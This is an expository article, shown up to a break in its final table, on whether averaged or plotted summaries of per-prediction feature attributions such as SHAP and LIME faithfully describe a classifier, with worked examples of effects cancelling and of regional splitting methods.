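# Whether summaries of many single-prediction explanations are faithful to the classifier they describe

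## How are explanations of single predictions turned into claims about a whole classifier?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as labeling an email as spam or not spam. It normally computes a score for each class, either a probability or a raw number with no fixed scale, and picks the class with the highest score. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees has too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why an input got a particular score.

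Feature-attribution methods try to explain a classifier's predictions one input at a time. They give each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a blood test result) an attribution, a number for how much the feature contributed to the classifier's score for a class. A positive attribution means the feature raised the score, and a negative one means it lowered it. The attributions of all the features for one prediction make up a local explanation.

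People seldom care about one prediction for its own sake. A hospital considering a risk model wants to know what the model relies on in general. So analysts compute local explanations for thousands of inputs and then average, rank, plot or cluster them. They use the resulting global summary to make claims about the whole classifier, such as that it relies on age more than on weight, or that it has three different ways of recognising a horse.

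### Three ways to explain one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which works on any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier. To explain a decision about a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and collects the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those scores, in which copies closer to the original count more. Each word's weight in the linear model is its attribution. The paper tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, the words with large attributions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

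Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs access to the network's internals. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start from the output score and pass it back one layer at a time. Each neuron splits its share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed, so the total stays the same at every layer down to the pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same procedure to words. Keeping the total constant does not determine how the score is divided. Bach and colleagues point out that giving every input a share with the same sign as the score would also preserve the total, but then no feature could count against the decision. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

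The third method, SHAP, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected score when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME and LRP have the same form as SHAP, a base value plus one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values, among explanations of this form, have three properties together: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes more.

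### The SHAP formula and the problem of absent features

Let the input have $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect if one knew only the features in a set $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

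The difficulty is $v(S)$. Most classifiers cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so something has to stand in for the absent features, and there are two usual choices:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The first, conditional SHAP, fills in the absent features $\bar S$ from cases that share the known values. The second, interventional SHAP, fills them in from all the data, regardless of the known values.

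Suppose a toy spam filter has two features, whether an email contains "free" and whether it contains "prize". The filter gives 10 points for "free" and none for "prize". Of every 100 emails, 40 contain both words, 40 contain neither, 10 contain only "free" and 10 contain only "prize", so the average score is 5. The prediction to be explained is the score of 10 for an email that contains both words.

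If one knows nothing about the email, the expected score is 5. If one knows that "free" is there, it is 10. The two versions of SHAP part ways only when one knows about "prize" alone. Half of all emails contain "free", so filling in from the data at large gives 5. But 40 of the 50 emails with "prize" also contain "free", so filling in from those gives 8. Two features have two orderings, and each attribution is the average of two changes:

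| | "free" | "prize" |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½[(10 − 5) + (10 − 5)] = 5 | ½[(5 − 5) + (10 − 10)] = 0 |
| Conditional | ½[(10 − 5) + (10 − 8)] = 3.5 | ½[(8 − 5) + (10 − 10)] = 1.5 |

Both rows add up to 5, the difference between this email's score and the average. But conditional SHAP attributes almost a third of that difference to "prize", a word the filter doesn't use.

The same happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

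That seems to favor the interventional version for someone who wants to know about the classifier, but this version runs the classifier on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a toddler's age with an adult's height. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both versions as seriously flawed, the conditional one because it requires a further model of how the features go together. The two versions agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and then approximated it by assuming independence. According to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, practitioners now mostly use the interventional version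 because sampling from a conditional distribution is hard. The "SHAP values" reported in two papers can therefore be different quantities.

### From many explanations to one claim

Looking at a few good explanations is not enough, because one explanation does not show how far it generalises. LIME's linear model only has to match the classifier near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues warned from the start that a feature can matter there and not elsewhere, or the reverse. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World (2026)* gives the example of a doctor who sees the SHAP value for one patient's age and assumes that patients of a similar age have similar values. Their values can differ, because the effect of age can depend on everything else about the patient.

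Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, tested this kind of guess on a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had the highest SHAP value, 0.48. From this they formed the general rule that any word more positive than "memorable", on a standard list of word sentiments, has a SHAP value of at least 0.48. The rule held for only 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it hold for 90% of them, they had to lower the bound to −0.01, which means little more than that positive words rarely lower the score.

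Looking at many explanations is the obvious remedy, and several kinds of summary are in common use.

| Summary | What the analyst computes | Kind of claim | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | The average size of a feature's attributions, without their signs | Importance | Age matters most to the model |
| Signed mean | The average of a feature's attributions, with their signs | Direction | High income counts against default |
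| Ranked word list | One combined score per word, in order | Importance, or what a word means to the classifier | These ten words mark a message as atheist |
| Effect curve | A feature's attribution at each of its values | A rule | Risk climbs once blood pressure passes 125 |
| Explanation cluster | Groups of inputs with similar local explanations | A set of strategies | The model has two routes to a high-risk verdict |

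*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presented two of the standard plots as replacements for importance bar charts and for partial dependence curves, which show the average output as one feature varies. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) then applied a set of summaries to models of medical data, including one of the risk of death among 14,407 people with 79 features each.

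The results from Lundberg and his co-authors show how much depends on the choice of summary. On a bar chart of mean absolute attributions, many medical tests look unimportant. When they plotted one dot per person instead, the same tests hardly mattered for most people but mattered a great deal for a few. Plotted against blood pressure, the attributions formed a cloud rather than a curve, because a reading of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts at different ages. They also clustered people by their attributions and found groups with similar risk for similar reasons. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot (2025)* goes a little further and describes such clusters as a map of the "pathways" by which different cases reach similar predictions. That is a claim about how the model works, which is stronger than saying that the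 attributions fall into groups.

In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) observe that any way of combining explanations makes assumptions about how they represent the whole classifier. For example, adding up attributions across texts assumes they are on the same scale, although the size of an attribution depends partly on how many words share the credit.

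### What it takes for a global claim to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the classifier computes its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier computed those answers. Human approval is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no simplified explanation can be perfectly faithful, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is.

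Even for a single prediction, the definition leaves choices open. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests can disagree even about one simple explanation. Suppose a filter flags any email containing "free" or "prize", and an explanation for an email with both words names only "free". The explanation passes the sufficiency test because the score stays high when "free" is the only word kept. It fails the comprehensiveness test because the score also stays high when only "free" is deleted, since "prize" still triggers the flag. Whether the explanation is good depends on whether it is read as claiming that "free" is enough to flag the email or that the email would not be flagged without it.

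By extension, a global claim is faithful if it is true of how the classifier computes its outputs across the inputs the claim covers. *L2GTX (2026)*, a method for summarising explanations of time-series classifiers, uses a similar idea called global faithfulness and scores it by degree. To make a claim testable, the analyst has to specify which inputs it covers and what classifier behaviour would make it false. For example, "The model relies on age" is too loose to test, but it could be restated as "Changing age alone moves the score by at least a tenth for most patients over 50."

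A global claim can go wrong in two places, and the first is the local explanations themselves. Suppose someone computes conditional SHAP for all 100 emails in the toy example and draws a bar chart of mean absolute attributions. "Free" gets 4.1 and "prize" gets 1.5, so the chart supports the claim that the filter uses both words. Adding more emails will not help, because every explanation has the same fault. Such errors may well be common, since the methods often disagree and cannot all be right about the same thing. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

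In the second case, the local explanations are right but the summary loses or adds information. Interventional SHAP gives the correct answer for every email in the example. "Free" gets +5 in the 50 emails that contain it and −5 in the 50 that do not, so its signed mean is zero even though it is the only word the filter uses. The same happens with any linear model, because interventional SHAP is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, and those distances always average to zero. The "memorable" rule instead added a regularity that the attributions did not have. Zhou and his co-authors checked the rule against SHAP values and not against the classifier's behaviour, so their 3.1% measures only summary error, and a rule could match the attributions perfectly and still be false of the classifier.

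Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found signs of both errors in one experiment. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. They trained simple classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then computed SHAP values for each sentence and averaged them over all sentences. Finally, they switched off features one at a time in 100 sentences and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

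Among the features active in a sentence, the sentence's own attributions correlated with the direction of the measured effects at 0.14 for a linear classifier and 0.09 for a small neural network. The averaged attributions correlated at −0.31 and −0.44. Averaging therefore lost information about direction, although the sentence's own attributions held little of it. For the neural network, the averaged attributions correlated better with the size of the effects than the sentence's own did (0.37 against 0.08). The mismatch can't all be attributed to SHAP, because the SHAP values explained the small classifiers while the test measured the language model itself.

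### Claims about the classifier and claims about the world

A plot of SHAP values for a model of hotel reviews can support the claim that the model relies on cleanliness. Many authors go further and draw conclusions about the world, such as that guests care about cleanliness. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. In 42% of those, the conclusions were about the data instead of the model. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, see the same habit among scientists, who know that they are describing a model but often imply that their findings hold for the real phenomenon.

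Using these explanations to make claims about the world requires assuming that the classifier has learned the world correctly, and even that is not enough. Ragodos and his co-authors simulated data in which the true relationship was linear, the features were independent and the model predicted well. SHAP and LIME still often got the signs and ranking of the true effects wrong. The formula above explains much of this for SHAP. Suppose that cleaner rooms make guests happier. A hotel that is dirtier than average gets a negative attribution for cleanliness, so reading that sign as the effect of cleanliness would wrongly suggest that cleaner rooms make guests less happy. That reading would be wrong about the classifier too. Dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average helps, but Ragodos and his co-authors still advise using such explanations only to suggest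 hypotheses.

What counts as an error also depends on the kind of claim. Crediting features that the model doesn't use is a fault in an audit of the model but helps in a search for genes. Chen and colleagues made interventional and conditional rankings of the features behind loan applicants' predicted risk of default, and set the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, as expected if it identifies the features the model uses. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes, because it also credits genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated gene.

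The newsgroup classifier shows why it helps to separate claims about a classifier from claims about the things it classifies. The word "Posting" points to atheism in that classifier, but we can't conclude anything about atheists from that. The finding was useful because it suggested that the classifier's 94% accuracy would not last outside the newsgroups. On a fresh set of web pages, the classifier got 57.3% right. A version that Ribeiro and his co-authors trained after removing many such words got 69.0%.

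## When does averaging hide what a classifier does?

Averaging hides a feature's effect when the feature raises the score for some inputs and lowers it for others. This requires an interaction, meaning that one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Every local explanation can then be accurate while the summary shows no effect, or shows one that is false for a sizeable minority of inputs.

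### Effects that cancel across inputs

Suppose a classifier judges card payments by checking whether the card and the shop come from the same country. There are two countries, A and B. Let $x_1$ be +1 for a card from A and −1 for a card from B, and define $x_2$ the same way for the shop. The score for "genuine" is $f=x_1x_2$, which is +1 when the countries match and −1 when they don't. Assume first that all four combinations of card country and shop country are equally common.

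Someone who knows only one of the two countries still expects a score of 0, so the whole score arrives with whichever feature comes second. The SHAP value of the card's country is therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(x_1x_2-0)\bigr]=\tfrac12\,x_1x_2.$$

The attribution to the card's country is +½ for payments that match and −½ for the rest, so the signed mean is 0, as it is in any linear model. But a linear model would have a sloping effect curve. Here the curve is flat, because half of the cards from A have an attribution of +½ and half have −½, and the same is true of the cards from B. An analyst looking at the curve would conclude that the card's country is irrelevant, although changing it flips the score of every payment. The mean absolute attribution is ½, so a bar chart of it would show that the feature matters.

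Exact cancellation needs an even balance, which makes it easy to dismiss as a curiosity. An uneven balance is worse in one respect, because the summary then looks informative. Suppose 90% of payments take place in A's shops, whichever card people use. Someone who knows only the card's country now expects a score of $0.9x_1-0.1x_1=0.8x_1$, and the SHAP value becomes

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[0.8x_1+x_1x_2\bigr]=\begin{cases}\;\;\,0.9x_1 & \text{in A's shops}\\ -0.1x_1 & \text{in B's shops.}\end{cases}$$

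The effect curve is now $0.8x_1$, which slopes upward even though the true effect for 10% of payments is $-x_1$. A reader would naturally conclude from the curve that the classifier treats cards from A as more trustworthy, but for those payments it does the opposite.

Looking at those payments one by one doesn't help much. SHAP assigns only $-0.1x_1$ to the card, a tenth of its true effect, and the other $-0.9x_1$ to the shop. Half of the card's SHAP value comes from adding the card before the shop is known, and at that step SHAP averages over shops that are mostly in A. Because a SHAP value is already an average, some of the cancellation happens before the explanations are summarised.

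In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) use the term aggregation bias for cases where a global effect does not properly represent many of the individual cases behind it. The loss of direction that Xie and Al-Moubayed measured when they averaged SHAP values over film reviews may be an example.

### What absolute values and individual curves keep

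Dropping the signs before averaging prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also removes their direction. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that one feature can have a larger mean absolute SHAP value than another and still have a slope of zero in the best linear summary of the model. Their proof uses a feature with a U-shaped effect, where high and low values both raise the output.

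That proof involves no interaction, and an effect curve would clearly show the U. So a large mean absolute attribution without an overall direction can mean either that the feature has a curved effect that is the same for everyone or that it has opposite effects on different groups. The table that Kim and colleagues propose adds linear coefficients and a measure of how well the linear summary fits. A poor fit would be a warning sign in both cases but wouldn't show which one applies.

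The size of the average attribution also depends partly on the data. With 90% of shops in A, the mean absolute attribution is 0.82 for the card and 0.18 for the shop. A bar chart would show the card as more than four times as important as the shop, although the formula uses both features in the same way.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid both losses. To draw one, the analyst takes a single payment, varies the card's country while holding everything else fixed, and records the score for each country. In the example, the curves would rise for A's shops and fall for B's.

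| Summary for the card's country | Shops split evenly | 90% of shops in A |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Effect curve | flat | $0.8x_1$ |
| Individual curves | half rise, half fall | 90% rise, 10% fall |
| One curve per shop country | $x_1$ and $-x_1$ | $x_1$ and $-x_1$ |

Individual curves can be hard to read. There is one line per case, so in a large dataset the lines cover each other and interesting ones disappear (Britton, 2019, *VINE*). Lines of different shapes also show that there is an interaction, but not which other feature is responsible (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022, *REPID*). We would like to have the last row of the table, but that requires knowing to separate the cases by the shop's country.

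### Three effect curves with the same weakness

The most common effect curve is the partial dependence curve. It sets the feature to a value $v$ in every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs:

$$PD_j(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f\bigl(v,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for all the other features of case $i$. This is the average of the individual curves, so rising and falling curves cancel.

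Partial dependence, like interventional SHAP, also runs the classifier on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves were designed to avoid this. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each case, the analyst moves the feature from the lower end to the upper end of the interval containing its value and records the change in output. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval and adds the averages from left to right to get the curve. This deals with unrealistic combinations, but changes can still cancel in the average because the outputs for cases in the same interval can move in opposite directions.

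A SHAP dependence plot shows one dot per case, so the spread is visible unless someone draws or imagines a trend line through the dots. But the plot shrinks the spread because SHAP divides an interaction equally among the features involved. A feature gets half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one. In one simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, a feature had a slope of +3 or −3 depending on a second feature, and the slopes in the SHAP plot were half as steep.

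One remedy is to report the spread next to the average. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) does this for ALE. In its example, the effect of $X_2$ is $+5X_2$ when $X_3$ is positive and $-5X_2$ otherwise, and the ALE curve for $X_2$ is flat. RHALE adds the standard deviation of the individual slopes, which is 5, and a plot of their distribution, which has one peak at −5 and another at +5.

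But the spread depends on the intervals. With 100 cases and 20 equal intervals, the estimates were far from the true values of 0 and 5. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that an interval overstates the spread if the average slope changes within it, so a badly chosen interval can suggest an interaction that isn't there. RHALE therefore sets the intervals automatically, and in this example it uses only one.

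Their treatment of $X_3$ is less convincing. RHALE gives it an average effect and a spread of zero, and they take this to confirm that $X_3$ is unrelated to the output. But $X_3$ decides the sign of the effect of $X_2$, and moving it across zero changes the output by $10X_2$. RHALE does not detect this because it measures slopes, and a step has a slope of zero everywhere except at the step. In a very similar example, Herbinger and her co-authors applied ALE to a neural network using differences across intervals, and the feature that controlled the switch had a large spread where its value was near zero.

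### Splitting the data until the effects agree

A measure of spread warns that an average conceals something. Regional methods try to find out what, by looking for groups of cases in which the feature has the same effect. REPID does this for one feature at a time:

1. Compute the individual curve of every case and shift each curve so that it averages zero. Two cases that differ only in their overall score then have the same curve.
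2. Measure how far the curves lie from their average. For a group of cases $A$ and a grid of values $v_k$, the spread is $R(A)=\sum_k\sum_{i\in A}\bigl(h_i(v_k)-\bar h_A(v_k)\bigr)^2$, where $h_i$ is the shifted curve of case $i$ and $\bar h_A$ is the group's average curve.
3. Try every way of cutting the data in two on some other feature, such as "temperature below 15" against "15 and above", and keep the cut that leaves the smallest total spread in the two parts.
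4. Repeat inside each part until the gains become too small or the groups do, and report one average curve per group.

The shift in the first step removes everything that does not involve the feature of interest. Herbinger and colleagues prove that what remains in $R$ comes only from interactions.

In the card example with 90% of shops in A, the average curve is $0.8x_1$. The curves for A's shops are 0.2 away from it at each point and the curves for B's shops are 1.8 away, so the mean squared distance is $0.9\times0.2^2+0.1\times1.8^2=0.36$. Splitting the shops by country reduces this to zero, because the regional curves are then $x_1$ for A and $-x_1$ for B, which shows the minority's effect at full size.

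In REPID's first demonstration, the simulated effect of one feature, $x_2$, had a slope of 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two other features, $x_1$ and $x_3$. A random forest (a model made of many decision trees) learned this effect from 500 cases. REPID first split the cases on $x_3$, which has the stronger influence on the slope, and this removed 83.5% of the spread. Splitting both halves on $x_1$ brought the total to 97.5%.

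GADGET, the method in the later paper by Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, extends this to ALE and SHAP as well as partial dependence. It can also search for one set of regions for several features at once by adding up their spreads. One shared set is easier to read than a separate set per feature, but it also splits some features' effects unnecessarily. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a bike-rental model in which the effect of humidity doesn't depend on any other feature. A shared set of regions would still show that effect separately for working days and days off, because the effect of the hour of the day differs between them.

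*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) finds similar regions by looking for where different explanation methods agree. This works because, if two methods fill in absent features in the same way, any difference between them comes from how they count interactions. In the card example, the effect of the card is $0.8x_1$ with nothing else known and $x_1x_2$ with the shop known. The two effects agree once the shop's country is fixed. GRANITE can also compare conditional with interventional explanations, and it then looks for regions where the features depend less on each other.

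### Bike rentals and risk scores

The standard example is a dataset of hourly bike rentals from 2011 and 2012. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on ten features and applied GADGET to the ALE curves. Splitting the data once, into working days and other days, removed 88% of the spread in the effects of the two features they had selected, the hour and whether it was a working day. On working days, predicted rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours and dip in between. On other days the pattern reverses. The global curve for the hour blends the two patterns and describes neither kind of day well.

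Herbinger and her co-authors' second, higher-stakes example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They trained their own classifier to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant as high or low risk, using 3,373 defendants and five features: age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On the global curves, predicted risk falls with age and rises steeply with prior crimes up to about ten. The average gaps between African-American and Caucasian defendants and between women and men are slight.

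GADGET split the data by age, at about 32, and then by prior crimes, which removed 86% of the spread. Risk drops quickly with age for people with few prior crimes and is low by 32, but it declines slowly for people with more than four. The gaps by ethnicity and gender are small for older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many, but larger for older defendants with many and younger ones with few. Someone using the global plots to audit this classifier for bias would have underestimated the problem for the latter two groups. Herbinger and colleagues are clear that this finding about the imitation doesn't support conclusions about COMPAS itself.

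### Putting a number on what the average conceals

These percentages measure how much of the spread a set of regions removes, not how much of the model an analyst would understand after seeing the plots. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that gives each feature two scores, both in the units of the output. The importance score is how much the feature's average curve moves the prediction, and the heterogeneity score is how far individual effects typically lie from that curve. A third score, explained variance, is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that someone could reproduce by adding up the curves.

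In a neural network trained on the bike data with eleven features, the hour was the most important feature. It had an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96, so its average curve was typically off by almost as much as it moved the prediction. With one global curve per feature, the explanation reproduced 70.3% of the variance. Effector then split the hour's curve by working and non-working days, and split the non-working days again by temperature and the working days by year. This raised the explained variance by 18.7 percentage points. Splitting the temperature curve added 1.1 points, for a total of 90.2%.

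Effector rejected the other candidates. Splitting the curve for "working day" by hour and year would have added 5.5 points on its own, but after the hour had been split it made the explanation worse, because the two splits captured the same interaction and adding both counted it twice. A search that uses only spread would have kept both splits, since both features have a large spread.

After these splits, the heterogeneity of the hour's effect was still 55 rentals, down from 96. GADGET's percentages use squared distances, and on that scale the drop is roughly two thirds.

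Explained variance gives little weight to rare cases, so Gkolemis and colleagues are too generous when they write that a user who studies the curves and the accepted splits understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour. If only 1% of shops were in country B, the single global curve in the card example would explain 96% of the variance and still have the wrong sign for every payment in B. If 0.2% were in B, splitting would add less than the one percentage point that Effector required to accept a split in the bike example, so Effector would report only the global curve. An auditor who cares about a small group has to look at that group directly.

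### What regional splits miss

The regions are boxes with straight edges, so they suit effects that switch at a threshold better than effects that change gradually. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tests this with CALM, a prediction model that has one curve per feature and region. In one simulation, the effect of $x_2$ changed smoothly with $x_3$ and cancelled out on average. A model with a single curve per feature explained 53% of the variance in the outcome. CALM divided $x_3$ into four ranges and explained 96%, close to the 97% explained by a model that could represent the interaction directly. The approximation was good, but the four ranges are not four modes of behaviour, because the effect changes smoothly across them.

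Choosing one cut at a time creates a more serious gap. Consider $f=x_1x_2x_3$, with each feature +1 or −1 at equal odds. The effect of $x_1$ is positive when $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sign and negative when they differ. Cutting on $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves on both sides. The spread of the curves doesn't fall until both cuts are in place, so a search that requires every cut to reduce the spread never makes the first one. GADGET's guarantee that it eventually finds regions without interactions assumes that it keeps cutting for long enough and that the analyst has let it cut on all the relevant features.

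That second condition is easy to violate. In the bike example, Herbinger and her co-authors first screened the features for interactions, and only the hour and the working day passed. When they added temperature anyway because it seemed plausible, GADGET split the working days by temperature and removed a further 15% of the hour's spread.

SHAP makes deep interactions harder to find because it gives each feature a smaller share of them. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an effect that depended on $x_3$ first, then on $x_4$ or $x_5$, and in some cases on $x_2$ as well. All versions of GADGET found the first split in all 30 runs. On a boosted-tree model, GADGET also made second-level splits in at least 90% of runs when it used partial dependence or ALE, but in only 10% when it used SHAP values computed once for the whole dataset. Recomputing the SHAP values inside each region raised this to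 87%, but takes a lot of computation.

The approach leaves more unexplained in larger models. On a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and her co-authors narrowed the search to 12 features and ended with five regions, which removed 67% of the spread in those 12. They conclude that the approach works well when interactions are not too local.

### When the search finds false regions

Correlated features can make GADGET split on the wrong feature. Herbinger and her co-authors simulated a feature, $x_1$, whose effect was positive when $x_3$ was above zero and negative when it was below. When the correlation between the two was 0.7 or less, GADGET always made its first cut on $x_3$. At a correlation of 0.9, with a neural network and partial dependence curves, it cut on $x_1$ instead in 30% of runs. With SHAP this happened in one run out of 30, and with ALE it never did. The network predicted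 well in all these runs, so the error couldn't be detected from its accuracy. The error arises because partial dependence tests the network on combinations absent from its training data, such as a low $x_1$ with a high $x_3$, where its outputs are erratic. As a result, the regions partly describe how the network behaves on inputs it will never receive.

In another simulation, $x_1$ interacted with $x_2$, while $x_3$ was nearly a copy of $x_2$ and $x_4$ had no role. When GADGET could use all four features, it also cut on $x_3$ in every setting and sometimes on $x_4$. To prevent this, Herbinger and colleagues developed the screening procedure they used on the bike data. It shuffles the outcomes in the training data, retrains the model and measures each feature's spread, repeating this 100 or 200 times. A feature passes only if its spread in the real model is larger than in 95% of the retrained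 models. In the simulation, $x_3$ and $x_4$ never passed, and GADGET then cut only on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

A cut on $x_3$ is false as a claim about the simulated outcome, which has no interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$. It may well be true of the model, which could have learned such an interaction because $x_3$ is such a good substitute for $x_2$. The screening compares the model with models trained on noise, so it removes interactions that a model could have picked up by accident. That is right for someone who wants to learn about the world, but it hides something else from an auditor, because an accidental interaction is still part of how the classifier computes its outputs.

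The share of spread removed does little to guard against false regions. Splitting a set of curves in two never increases their total squared distance from the group averages, and a search over many features and thresholds will nearly always find a split that reduces it. A better check is whether regions found on one part of the data also reduce the spread on another part. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) notes that the choice between training and held-out data has hardly been studied for effect curves, although it is known to bias some other measures, including SHAP.

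The closest thing to a large test of whether regions recur comes from CALM, whose developers refitted it on five overlapping portions of each of 24 datasets, with 376 features in total. For 77% of the features, all five refits agreed on whether to split the feature, and for 71% they agreed on all the features used for the cuts. Where the same cut recurred, its threshold barely changed. These figures probably overstate how consistently the regions themselves recur, because "no split" counts as agreement and CALM doesn't consider splitting features whose heterogeneity is below the median.

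## Does a global score near zero show that a feature is unused?

Analysts often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to ignore. An auditor might take a low value for ethnicity as evidence that a model doesn't use it, and a data scientist might drop the twenty features with the lowest values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote the same inference from a study of clinical trials, where Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

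A mean absolute SHAP value of zero does not show that a feature is unused. Absolute values, unlike signed ones, can't cancel across inputs, so the mean is zero only if the SHAP value is zero for every input. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature's interventional SHAP value can be 0 at every data point even though the function's output at those points depends on the feature.

### A used feature that scores zero everywhere

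Their example has two features, and the data lie on a ring. The output varies with both features around the ring, but the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. This is possible because interventional SHAP pairs the first feature of one point with the second feature of another, and many of these pairs fall off the ring. The SHAP values on the ring therefore depend partly on the function's values off the ring, which the data don't constrain.

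Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the function with a linear program. They divided the plane into cells and treated the function's value in each cell as an unknown. SHAP values are weighted sums of these unknowns, so they could constrain the first feature's SHAP value to be zero in every cell that contains data. Under that constraint, the program maximized the difference between the outputs of two cells that differ only in the first feature. The method also works on smaller grids, down to a three-by-three grid with data in only four cells.

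Suppose the data are four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The classifier's score is $f=-x_1$ at these points, $3x_1$ at the four corners (±1, ±1), which never occur in the data, and 0 at (0, 0).

Take the input (1, 0). Someone who knows neither feature expects a score of 0, the average. Someone who knows only that $x_1=1$ fills in $x_2$ from all the data. Half of the time $x_2$ is 0 and the score is −1, and half of the time it is ±1 and the score is 3, so the expected score is 1. Someone who knows only that $x_2=0$ expects 0. The true score is −1, which gives

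$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(-1-0)\bigr]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(-1-1)\bigr]=-1.$$

Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected score by 1, because of the corners, and learning it second lowers the score by 1. This cancellation happens inside a single SHAP value, so dropping the signs afterwards can't undo it. The same calculation for the other inputs gives:

| Input | Score | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Share of data | Share after shuffling |
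|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | ¼ | ⅛ |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ | ⅛ |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | ⅛ |
| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | ⅛ |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

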